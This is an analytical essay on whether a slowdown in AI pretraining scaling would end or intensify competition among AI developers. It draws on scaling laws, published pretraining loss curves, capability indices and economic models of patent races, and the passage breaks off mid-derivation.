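# Would a scaling slowdown end or intensify the AI race?

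## What do "scaling slowdown" and "AI race" mean?

From about 2020 to 2024, leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improved their language models mainly by making them bigger. Each new model had more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), learned from more text and took far more computing power to train. In late 2024, news reports said that the results of this method had begun to disappoint the companies. They were competing hard with one another, and American politicians of both parties have since described AI as a race that the United States must win against China.

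Bad news of this kind might lead competitors to give up, because the prize now looks more distant and more expensive. They might instead look for another way to reach it, or push harder because a leader who can no longer pull away is worth chasing. Commentators have raised all of these possibilities. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a race that stalls and ends in an "AI winter", a long loss of money and interest, with the disappointment spreading even to lines of research that experts rate more highly. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, lists a winter among the possible outcomes but judges a change of method likely. The paper also sketches a crowded field in which more companies catch up with the leaders and compete for the next breakthrough.

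These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because people use "slowdown" for several different events and a race can intensify by one measure while easing by another.

### How developers improve a model

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The developer adjusts the model's parameters so that, across a very large body of text, it assigns a higher probability to whatever comes next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. At 10%, the error would be 2.3. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over text the model has not seen. A lower loss is better.

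This narrow score matters because of what good prediction requires. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining amounts to training a compressor, and that most other techniques only harness the intelligence it produces. The link between predicting and compressing is exact. Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) that the loss, measured in bits, is the least storage each piece of text needs on average when the reader has the same model.

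A scaling law is a measured regularity by which loss falls predictably as model size, data and computing power grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power spent on training, $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in $C$ shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. Because $\alpha$ is small, lowering the loss takes large increases in computing power. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) works through charts that OpenAI published in 2020, where the fitted curve has no floor and $\alpha$ is about 0.05. Halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took roughly a million times the computing power. With that exponent, going from 6 to 5 takes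 about 38 times as much, from 5 to 4 another 87 times, and from 4 to 3 another 315 times, so each equal reduction in loss requires a larger multiple than the last. Developers accepted such increases for years. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

Better methods reduce the computing power needed for each step along the curve without changing its shape. Forethought cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that each year developers used about four times more computing power, while improved algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third. Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic features of today's models fix the exponents, while the choice of data and architecture affects the coefficients (such as $A$). If they are right, most near-term gains from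 better methods will come from changes in the coefficients.

After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and receives rewards. Reasoning training is a form of this that rewards the model for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning. A developer might give the model a competition mathematics problem with a known answer, let it try many times, and adjust its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Microsoft AI (2026) designed such training to produce log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps, and tracked its model MAI-Thinking-1 on competition mathematics and programming tasks during the training. Log-linear means, roughly, that each doubling of training raises the score by the same amount.

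Inference compute is the computing power spent when someone uses the model. A model that writes ten pages of working before it answers needs far more of it than a model that answers at once. The developer pays for inference with every question but pays for a pretraining run only once. Inference compute also has diminishing returns. Forethought notes that the accuracy of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, rose with the logarithm of computing power, both in training and in use, which means that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by about the same factor.

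Epoch AI points out that reasoning training and heavy inference compute arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Both also depend on pretraining. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge, so a developer who shifts money towards reasoning still needs a good pretrained model to start from.

### Three different slowdowns

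News reports in 2024 seldom made clear which of three things had gone wrong. The distinction still matters now that pretraining has picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

**Loss falls less than the scaling law predicts.** If the exponent is 0.05 and the loss has no floor, ten times the computing power should cut the loss by about 11%. If it cuts the loss by only 4%, the law has failed at that size. A disappointing product doesn't show that the law has failed if the loss fell by the predicted 11%.

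Scaling could fail because of a shortage of text. Caputo reports an estimate that the world's total stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Leading models in early 2025 seemed to use about 15 trillion, and companies were apparently already running into trouble. Developers can train a model on the same text repeatedly, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists as open questions when repetition stops helping and under what conditions scaling laws break down.

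A scaling slowdown is evidence about pretraining, which is one technical approach to the goal. It should make every competitor less confident that pretraining can reach that goal, since they all train on much the same public text. It also makes planning harder. In Caputo's account, companies could commit huge sums because they could use the scaling laws to predict roughly what they would get.

**Developers stop multiplying computing power.** Even if the scaling law holds, loss will level off if nobody pays for the next multiplication. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that diminishing returns place a growing operational burden on developers, which only repeated efficiency gains in hardware, algorithms and systems can contain.

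Developers may also hold back on scaling because they have found a way to improve models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report. By Forethought's figures, that is less than five times what GPT-4 took, whereas training compute had grown seventyfold between earlier generations.

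A competitor who sees a rival hold back from scaling learns about the rival's budget or plans, but little about whether further scaling would work. The competitor can still use the scaling law to estimate the cost of the next improvement and, if it is richer, may decide to pay. It could also easily misread the rival's decision, since a company that has run short of money can look much like one that has found a better method.

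**A scaling slowdown can mean that lower loss brings less useful ability, even if developers meet every loss target.** *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, reversed direction, got worse, or stayed flat and then jumped. This is evidence against forecasting ability from loss, more than evidence that lowering loss has stopped being useful. If ability on a task jumps late, a developer who stops early misses the gain.

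*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites contrary evidence that loss corresponded to ability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Both findings can be true, because two models with equal loss may have equal ability even if ability changes unevenly as loss falls.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), compares OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5, whose loss is about 3% lower, scores 137. The reasoning model o1 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 142.5. The gain from reasoning was therefore larger than the gain that came with lower loss. The comparison doesn't include the cost of each gain, which a competitor would most want to know.

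If reducing a model's loss turns out to improve its abilities less than expected, success with pretraining becomes less valuable, so the alternatives look better. That finding doesn't settle whether pretraining will work.

### A race without a finish line

Some critics reject the word "race". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that AI competition, unlike the space race to the Moon, has no finish line. Capabilities accumulate, and a lead brings a temporary advantage. Knowledge also leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. AI products also lack strong network effects, where each new customer makes a product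 more valuable to the others, so an early winner cannot count on keeping its market.

Arbel and Tokson write mainly about the United States and China, and they address the best argument against their view. If AI becomes good enough at AI research to build its own successors, a small lead could compound into a permanent one. They doubt this would happen, because scaling laws show returns far below exponential and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. The bottleneck argument is stronger, because scaling laws describe the effect of adding computing power while methods stay the same, and the argument about self-improvement concerns how fast the methods would change.

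The effect of a slowdown does not depend on settling this. A lead that lasts six months can still be worth a great deal to a company, and a company that wants one will react to bad news about how to get it. What the objection does rule out is measuring the race by who is closest to the end. Its intensity is a different matter, and there are at least five ways to measure it:

- the number of competitors at or near the frontier;
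- total spending on the goal by all of them;
- spending on one route, such as pretraining;
- the closeness of the leaders, for instance the months between a leading model and the first equal from someone else;
- the willingness to give up safety for speed, for instance by shortening the tests before a release.

In Caputo's crowded field, several of these move in different directions. If larger pretraining runs stop producing worthwhile gains, the leading companies need fewer scarce chips. Chips become easier to get, and newcomers can afford to catch up with the stalled leaders. The number of competitors rises and the gap between them narrows, while the leaders spend less on pretraining. Total spending could rise or fall. Large technology companies have put billions into single AI developers because the returns looked fairly predictable, and they might spread their investments over many firms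 if progress came to depend on uncertain breakthroughs. Caputo adds that the crowding may never happen, because another input, such as chips specialised for inference, could become the main constraint and give the incumbents the advantage again.

Forethought describes nearly the reverse. If financial returns grow faster than the resources invested, the likely result is a few players, each investing as much as it can. That race is weak if measured by the number of competitors, but intense if measured by spending.

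Willingness to give up safety for speed bears most directly on how dangerous a race is, but it is also the hardest measure for outsiders to observe. Arbel and Tokson expect racing to reduce caution in general, but none of the other four measures shows how willing a company is to make that trade. A company can double its spending and still lengthen its safety tests, while many poor, closely matched firms can skip tests on small budgets.

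### Exit and redirection

A competitor that cuts its spending on pretraining may be exiting the race or redirecting its effort within it. A company exits when it stops pursuing the goal, for example by cancelling its next pretraining run and selling tools built on someone else's model. If it gives the chips from the cancelled run to reasoning training instead, it is redirecting, because it still pursues the same goal by another route. Pretraining budgets alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

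Mateusz suggests that bounded, tool-like uses of AI might become more profitable than pushing the frontier, in which case a company could leave the race while its AI business grows. Companies that redirect spending from pretraining to reasoning training seldom do so completely, because reasoning training starts with a pretrained model. A company may cut its pretraining budget by half and still raise its total spending.

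How a competitor responds to bad news depends largely on its fallback, meaning what it can do instead of following its current route. It is more likely to leave the race if it can get a payoff elsewhere, and more likely to change course if there is another route to the same prize. This is why economic models of quitting can predict opposite responses to the same bad news.

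## Did AI progress slow when pretraining gains did?

The debate over a slowdown began with three news reports in one week of November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets, that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that a large Claude model from Anthropic was late.

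Two of the companies' chief executives publicly disputed that scaling was slowing. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on X that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a podcast interview that people had announced barriers to scaling before, and that scaling would probably continue. In a conference talk that December, Sutskever argued that pretraining in its existing form would end because the supply of data had stopped growing.

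Everyone in this exchange had a financial interest in what they said. Altman and Amodei needed investors to pay for larger data centres, and Sutskever's new company was asking investors to back a different approach. Their claims also didn't quite contradict each other, because Sutskever was talking about one stage of training, while Altman's slogan could cover progress from any source, including o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. They could both be right if pretraining stalled but models kept improving.

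### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3

OpenAI released its large new pretrained model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and most observers found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster". Anthropic's internal index of ability ranks GPT-4.5 higher, at 137 to Claude 3.6 Sonnet's 132.9, according to figures reported by 机器之心. GPT-4.5 was apparently better overall but worse at programming, the task customers would pay most for.

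GPT-5 followed in August 2025. People had expected a model of that name since late 2023, and many found it a smaller improvement than they had hoped. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the smaller step mostly by how OpenAI used its compute. OpenAI had historically multiplied training compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered generation, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found a better use for its chips.

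Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more computing power for pretraining than for post-training, which is all the later training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining, and it cost far less because post-training was so small. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining while still spending $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

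OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 but did not apply the new techniques to it. According to Epoch AI, post-training a model of that size would have required more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had the time or computing power for. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and a delay would have cost revenue. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

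In November 2025, Google gave the first strong public evidence that pretraining gains had not stopped. In a post on the day Gemini 3 launched, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training, and said the pretraining gain over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. But Google published no loss figures, and a launch-day post is weak evidence of how much of that score came from pretraining.

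### The loss figures of late 2026

Outsiders could not check any of this until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses to support a proposal that companies set common limits on them. OpenAI had measured 13 of its models on the same sample of text from its own codebase, and had kept that sample out of their training.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to the Chinese press report *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026). Then it almost stopped falling. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, but its loss was only slightly lower, according to the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The decline resumed with GPT-5.3. By November 2026 the loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 0.732 for a model it had not released.

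Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these points. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

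The earlier fitted line averages over two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as much as the line falls between 2022 and early 2026, so nearly all the improvement in those years came at the start. From GPT-4 to the reasoning model o3, two years later, the loss changed by less than 0.01. Progress in 2026 therefore looks partly like a return to the pace of 2022 and 2023 after a long pause, though the estimate of that earlier pace rests on only two models.

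Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. The curve is based on different data, so its losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's, but the direction of the two curves can. According to 机器之心's figures, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. It was still 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model that November.

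Anthropic's loss also stopped falling for about eight months, but otherwise declined fairly steadily. It fell by 0.029 in the fourteen months before April 2026 and by 0.025 in the seven months after, which is not quite twice as fast. Even that may overstate the speedup, because Mythos Preview is plotted at its release date and must have existed for some time before then, whereas the November model is plotted without waiting for a release. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never flattened as much.

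### Ability rose while loss stood still

The capability scores show a different pattern from the losses. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal index, and both sets of figures are as reported by 机器之心. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are on different scales. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only as available to the public, which favours Claude.

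| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

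Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the score rose by 22 points. The three Claude Sonnet models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Measured by pretraining loss alone, OpenAI and Anthropic would have appeared to make almost no progress during some of their most productive months.

Epoch AI's public index shows a real slowdown in ability, but it came before the news reports. The leading score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. By February 2026 it had reached 156.2, a rise of about 16 points a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes the irony that Epoch AI dates the start of this faster trend to 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

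In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration more formally on four measures: its own index, a mathematics index, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete 50% of the time. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then scored each curve on how well it predicted the next six months.

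On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not targeted with reinforcement learning. It could also be because Epoch AI had just one year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

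The companies also did not all speed up at the same time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts, separates the index by developer and finds one break each for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Since OpenAI held the lead for some time after its break, its acceleration looked like the whole industry's. On this reading, large-scale reasoning training may simply have sped up Anthropic a year or more after it sped up OpenAI.

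Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that AI models were still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Did the gains come from longer answers?

The philosopher Toby Ord accepted in 2025 that reasoning models were much better, but argued that the method behind the improvement was expensive. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a longer chain of reasoning. Much of the higher score then comes from the chain's length, which the developer has to pay for again with every question, unlike a gain from pretraining.

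Ord's case rests partly on the two logarithmic curves that OpenAI published with o1, which plot its accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. If $I$ is inference compute and $R$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, the two relationships are approximately

$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10} I \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{score} = c + \tfrac{b}{2}\log_{10} R$$

with $a$, $b$ and $c$ constant. Multiplying inference by 100 took the score from about 20% to about 80%, so $b$ is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The slope for reinforcement learning was almost exactly half as steep. To gain the same 60 points from training alone, a developer would need four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the computing power.

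When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the training budget, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total cost. Once it takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole run more than five times as expensive. Ord concluded that the cheap gains would soon run out. Similarly, Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that developers could, by one estimate, multiply post-training compute by ten every four months, but that such growth could not last much more than another year.

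The mechanism in Ord's argument has held up fairly well. The steady gains that Microsoft AI reported over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning were log-linear, as Ord described. METR researchers have also proposed a related hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use a long output and that progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly moves, according to Techkoll.

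The pessimistic forecast has been less accurate. Epoch AI's index rose from 156.2 in early February 2026 to 162.5 in June, a pace of about 18 points a year, which is no slower than before. However, each score is uncertain by about three points either way, and four months is a short time. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposing view, and a reader commenting on it sensibly suggests checking whether the cost of running the models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If the cost grows more slowly, longer answers can't be the main source of the progress.

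Ord may still have been right about how poorly reinforcement learning scales. Pretraining began to improve again around the time he and Epoch AI expected the easy gains from reasoning to fade, and it could have made up the difference. The figures published so far are not enough to separate pretraining's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

### Why loss stood still until 2026

One explanation is that the returns to pretraining were exhausted. GPT-4.5 is the best test of this, because OpenAI did enlarge its pretraining run. Its loss was about 4% below GPT-4's. If OpenAI's numbering is a guide, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, and the scaling law that OpenAI measured in 2020 would then predict a fall of 11%. The smaller fall does not by itself show that returns were exhausted, because OpenAI measured the 2020 law on other text, and both the exponent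 and the lowest achievable loss vary with the kind of text.

A better comparison is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which lowered the loss on the same code by 8%. OpenAI has not published how much computing power either model took. If GPT-4 took seventy times as much as GPT-3.5, a further tenfold increase should lower the loss by about 4.5%, and GPT-4.5 lowered it by nearly that much. If GPT-4 took only ten times as much, the same increase should have lowered the loss by another 8%, but GPT-4.5 lowered it by less than half that. The published losses are therefore consistent with the scaling law either holding or failing.

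Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and the loss per piece goes up even when the model is no worse. This could hide some real improvement after GPT-4. The change can't explain the flat losses from GPT-4o onwards unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

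A second explanation is that OpenAI tried to train larger models and failed, or kept putting it off. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could complete a large run, but one such run in three years, followed by a smaller flagship, is consistent with repeated trouble. If this is right, the obstacle was engineering, and a competitor with better engineers might not have faced it. Anthropic's shorter pause and Google's account of Gemini 3 both suggest this.

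The flat line also contains fewer independent results than it seems to. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, as do three successive Claude Sonnets, most likely because each company pretrained a model once and then kept improving it by other means. Such points show that nobody launched a bigger run, or at least that nobody sold a model from one, but they don't show what a bigger run would have achieved.

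That leaves the third explanation, that developers had better uses for their computing power. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 is the clearest evidence for it, and other leading models followed the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Many were also smaller than GPT-4. Epoch AI gives several reasons, including distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one, and the growing value of longer reasoning, which favours models that are cheap to run. A developer that matches its last model's loss with a smaller model has made progress in pretraining, but the gain is a lower running cost, which a chart of loss alone doesn't show.

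The third explanation seems to account for most of the pause, and engineering problems seem to have lengthened OpenAI's. Exhausted returns may have played some part with GPT-4.5, but the published figures can be explained without them.

### Why loss fell so fast in 2026

Ord suspects that the sharp bend in OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. The sample also consists of one company's code, which may not be representative of text in general. The main evidence against an artefact is that Anthropic's curve steepened in the same year on different data. That makes a real improvement likely, but it does not confirm the factor of seven, since Anthropic's change was much milder.

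A backlog of research and unused computing power at OpenAI fits the evidence best. gw points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a new model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated improvements together, and then used computing power it had built up but not yet put into pretraining. That computing power was an overhang, meaning that it made rapid progress possible once the obstacle was gone. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and gw infers that five to six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2, which is enough time to scale up at least once more.

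This is a forum user's reconstruction, and it relies on an executive's description of the company's own product. But it would explain the difference between the two companies. Anthropic's loss had kept falling through most of 2025, so it had a smaller backlog to release and its curve bent less.

Another possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research itself. According to 苏, Pachocki says they contributed only a small part of the 2026 improvement, and that most of it came from long-running research and computing power. He expects AI to produce fundamental advances in pretraining no earlier than 2027. Todd likewise thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. If AI assistance were the main cause, Anthropic's trend should bend about as sharply as OpenAI's, and it doesn't.

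Adding computing power to each training run may have mattered less since 2024 than it did before. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan attributes the gains of recent years mainly to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it now goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not given comparable figures for its GPT-6 models.

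### Which kind of slowdown it was

The strongest evidence of a pretraining slowdown is that developers stopped multiplying the computing power they used to pretrain their main models. They stopped mainly because reasoning training gave them more improvement for the same money. OpenAI also stopped because its larger runs went badly. There is much less evidence that the scaling law failed. GPT-4.5 is the only published test of the law at a larger size, and the result depends on a quantity that OpenAI has kept secret. Even if the law failed there, the failure did not last, because better methods and more computing power have since reduced the loss far below GPT-4.5's.

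It is harder to judge whether reductions in loss began to add less ability. They still added some in early 2025, when GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, even without further progress in reasoning training. The actual gain was 27. The comparison is crude because an index point may not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale, but METR found something similar with better tools. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. If lower loss has become less valuable, the change came while pretraining was improving fastest, and more than a year after the headlines about a wall.

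## When does bad news make competitors quit a race?

Economists have modelled this decision since the early 1990s, mostly for patent races. The firms in these models do not know whether the invention they want is possible. They grow more doubtful with each month that passes without success, and eventually they stop funding the work. In the simplest case, only one route leads to the invention, so a firm that abandons that route also leaves the race.

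### One route to the prize

*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) starts from a standard model with two firms, and the same reasoning holds for any number. All firms initially give the route the same probability $p_0$ of working. If it works, each active firm succeeds at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, independently of the others; otherwise no firm ever succeeds. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth $V$ and ends the race, and the others get nothing. Until then, every active firm pays $c$ a year. A firm can quit at any time but cannot come back, and every firm sees every failure.

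Let $X$ be the total effort so far in firm-years, so that three firms working for two years make six. If the route works, the chance of seeing no success after that much effort is $e^{-\lambda X}$. If it doesn't work, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the belief after $X$ firm-years of failure:

$$p(X) = \frac{p_0\,e^{-\lambda X}}{p_0\,e^{-\lambda X} + 1 - p_0}$$

A firm with belief $p$ expects to gain $p\lambda V$ from a year's work at the current rate, and it quits when this has fallen to the yearly cost. The stopping belief $p^*$ therefore satisfies

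$$p^*\lambda V = c$$

The rule is right in the long run here, even though it is based only on the current month. Without a success the belief can only fall, so a firm that expects to lose money on this month's work would expect to lose more on next month's. Continuing just to get more information isn't worthwhile either, because the only good news is a success, which ends the race.

Suppose firms start with a belief of 0.6 that a route works, and that one firm on a working route succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, an average wait of two years. The prize is 100 billion dollars and the cost is 10 billion dollars a year. Firms stop when their belief falls to 10/(0.5 × 100), or 0.2. The odds have to fall from 1.5 to 0.25, a factor of six, which takes $\ln 6/0.5$, or 3.58, firm-years without a success. Three firms get there in 1.19 years. If the prize is 1,000 billion dollars, the stopping belief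 is 0.02, which takes 8.59 firm-years to reach.

| Firm-years without success | Belief | Expected yearly gain, prize of 100 | Expected yearly gain, prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 24 | 238 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 18 | 178 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 3.58 | 0.20 | **10 (firms quit)** | 100 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 8.59 | 0.02 | 1 | **10 (firms quit)** |

Firms that quit at 0.2 still think the route has a 1 in 5 chance of working. If it does work, there was a 1 in 6 chance that they would fail for 3.58 firm-years and give up anyway. With the larger prize, the chance of abandoning a working route is only about 1 in 74.

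### What rivals, prizes and costs change

Firms with rivals quit sooner because they also learn from their rivals' failures. A single firm would work for 3.58 years before quitting, while three firms would do the same total work in a third of the time. Total spending is about 36 billion dollars either way.

Awaya and Krishna show that a rival affects a firm's decision to quit only by changing the firm's belief about whether the project can succeed. The threat that a rival will win first lowers what the firm can expect to earn from the race as a whole, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to quit sooner. As long as nobody has won, another week of work costs the same and, for a given belief, offers the same chance of success, however many others are trying.

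Real firms can also cut their spending without quitting. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) let each firm choose how intensely to work. As failures accumulate, firms become more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may eventually leave. At any given level of optimism, each firm tends to work harder when it has more competitors. But more competitors also make optimism fall faster, so spending at a given date is not always higher in a crowded race. A cut in a company's research budget could therefore be an early stage of exit, but the model also predicts cuts by firms that still think the prize is worth pursuing.

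A larger prize makes firms much harder to persuade to quit, although their total effort before quitting grows more slowly than the prize. Raising the prize from 100 to 1,000 multiplies that effort by 2.4, and each further tenfold increase adds about 4.6 firm-years. A race can last through decades of failure only if the success rate is also low, because failure is then weak evidence. With a prize of 1,000 and a success rate of 0.05, the stopping belief is again 0.2, but three firms would need about twelve years to reach it.

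Each of the three kinds of scaling slowdown changes a different part of this calculation. If pretraining loss stops following the scaling law, firms' belief that the route works falls. If lower loss brings less useful ability, the value of success, $V$, falls. If the next increase in computing power is too expensive, the cost $c$ has risen, which can drive firms out even when they have no doubts about the method. In the example, a yearly cost of 20 raises the stopping belief to 0.4 and cuts the total effort to 1.62 firm-years. At a yearly cost above 50, a firm would quit even if it were certain that the route worked.

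Costs in AI have been moving in that direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment in scaling if it fails to generate revenue. A company in a patent race earns nothing until it wins, whereas an AI company sells the models it makes along the way, so its $c$ is its cost minus the revenue from those sales. If that revenue covers its research costs, the company has no reason to quit, however pessimistic it becomes.

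### When a rival's success hurts or helps

In the example, losing the race is no worse than having quit it, since a loser just stops paying. But losing is often worse, because the winner's product destroys the loser's existing business. Besanko and Wu (2013) studied this case in *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning*. According to the summary in Das and Klein (2020), *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, they found that competitors experiment too much, staying on the uncertain route longer than would be best for them as a group.

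Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, derives limits on how far this can go. Let $D$ be the amount by which a rival's success leaves a loser worse off than if nobody had won. Translated into the terms of the example, and provided that firms never work harder as their belief falls, the belief at which they all stop satisfies

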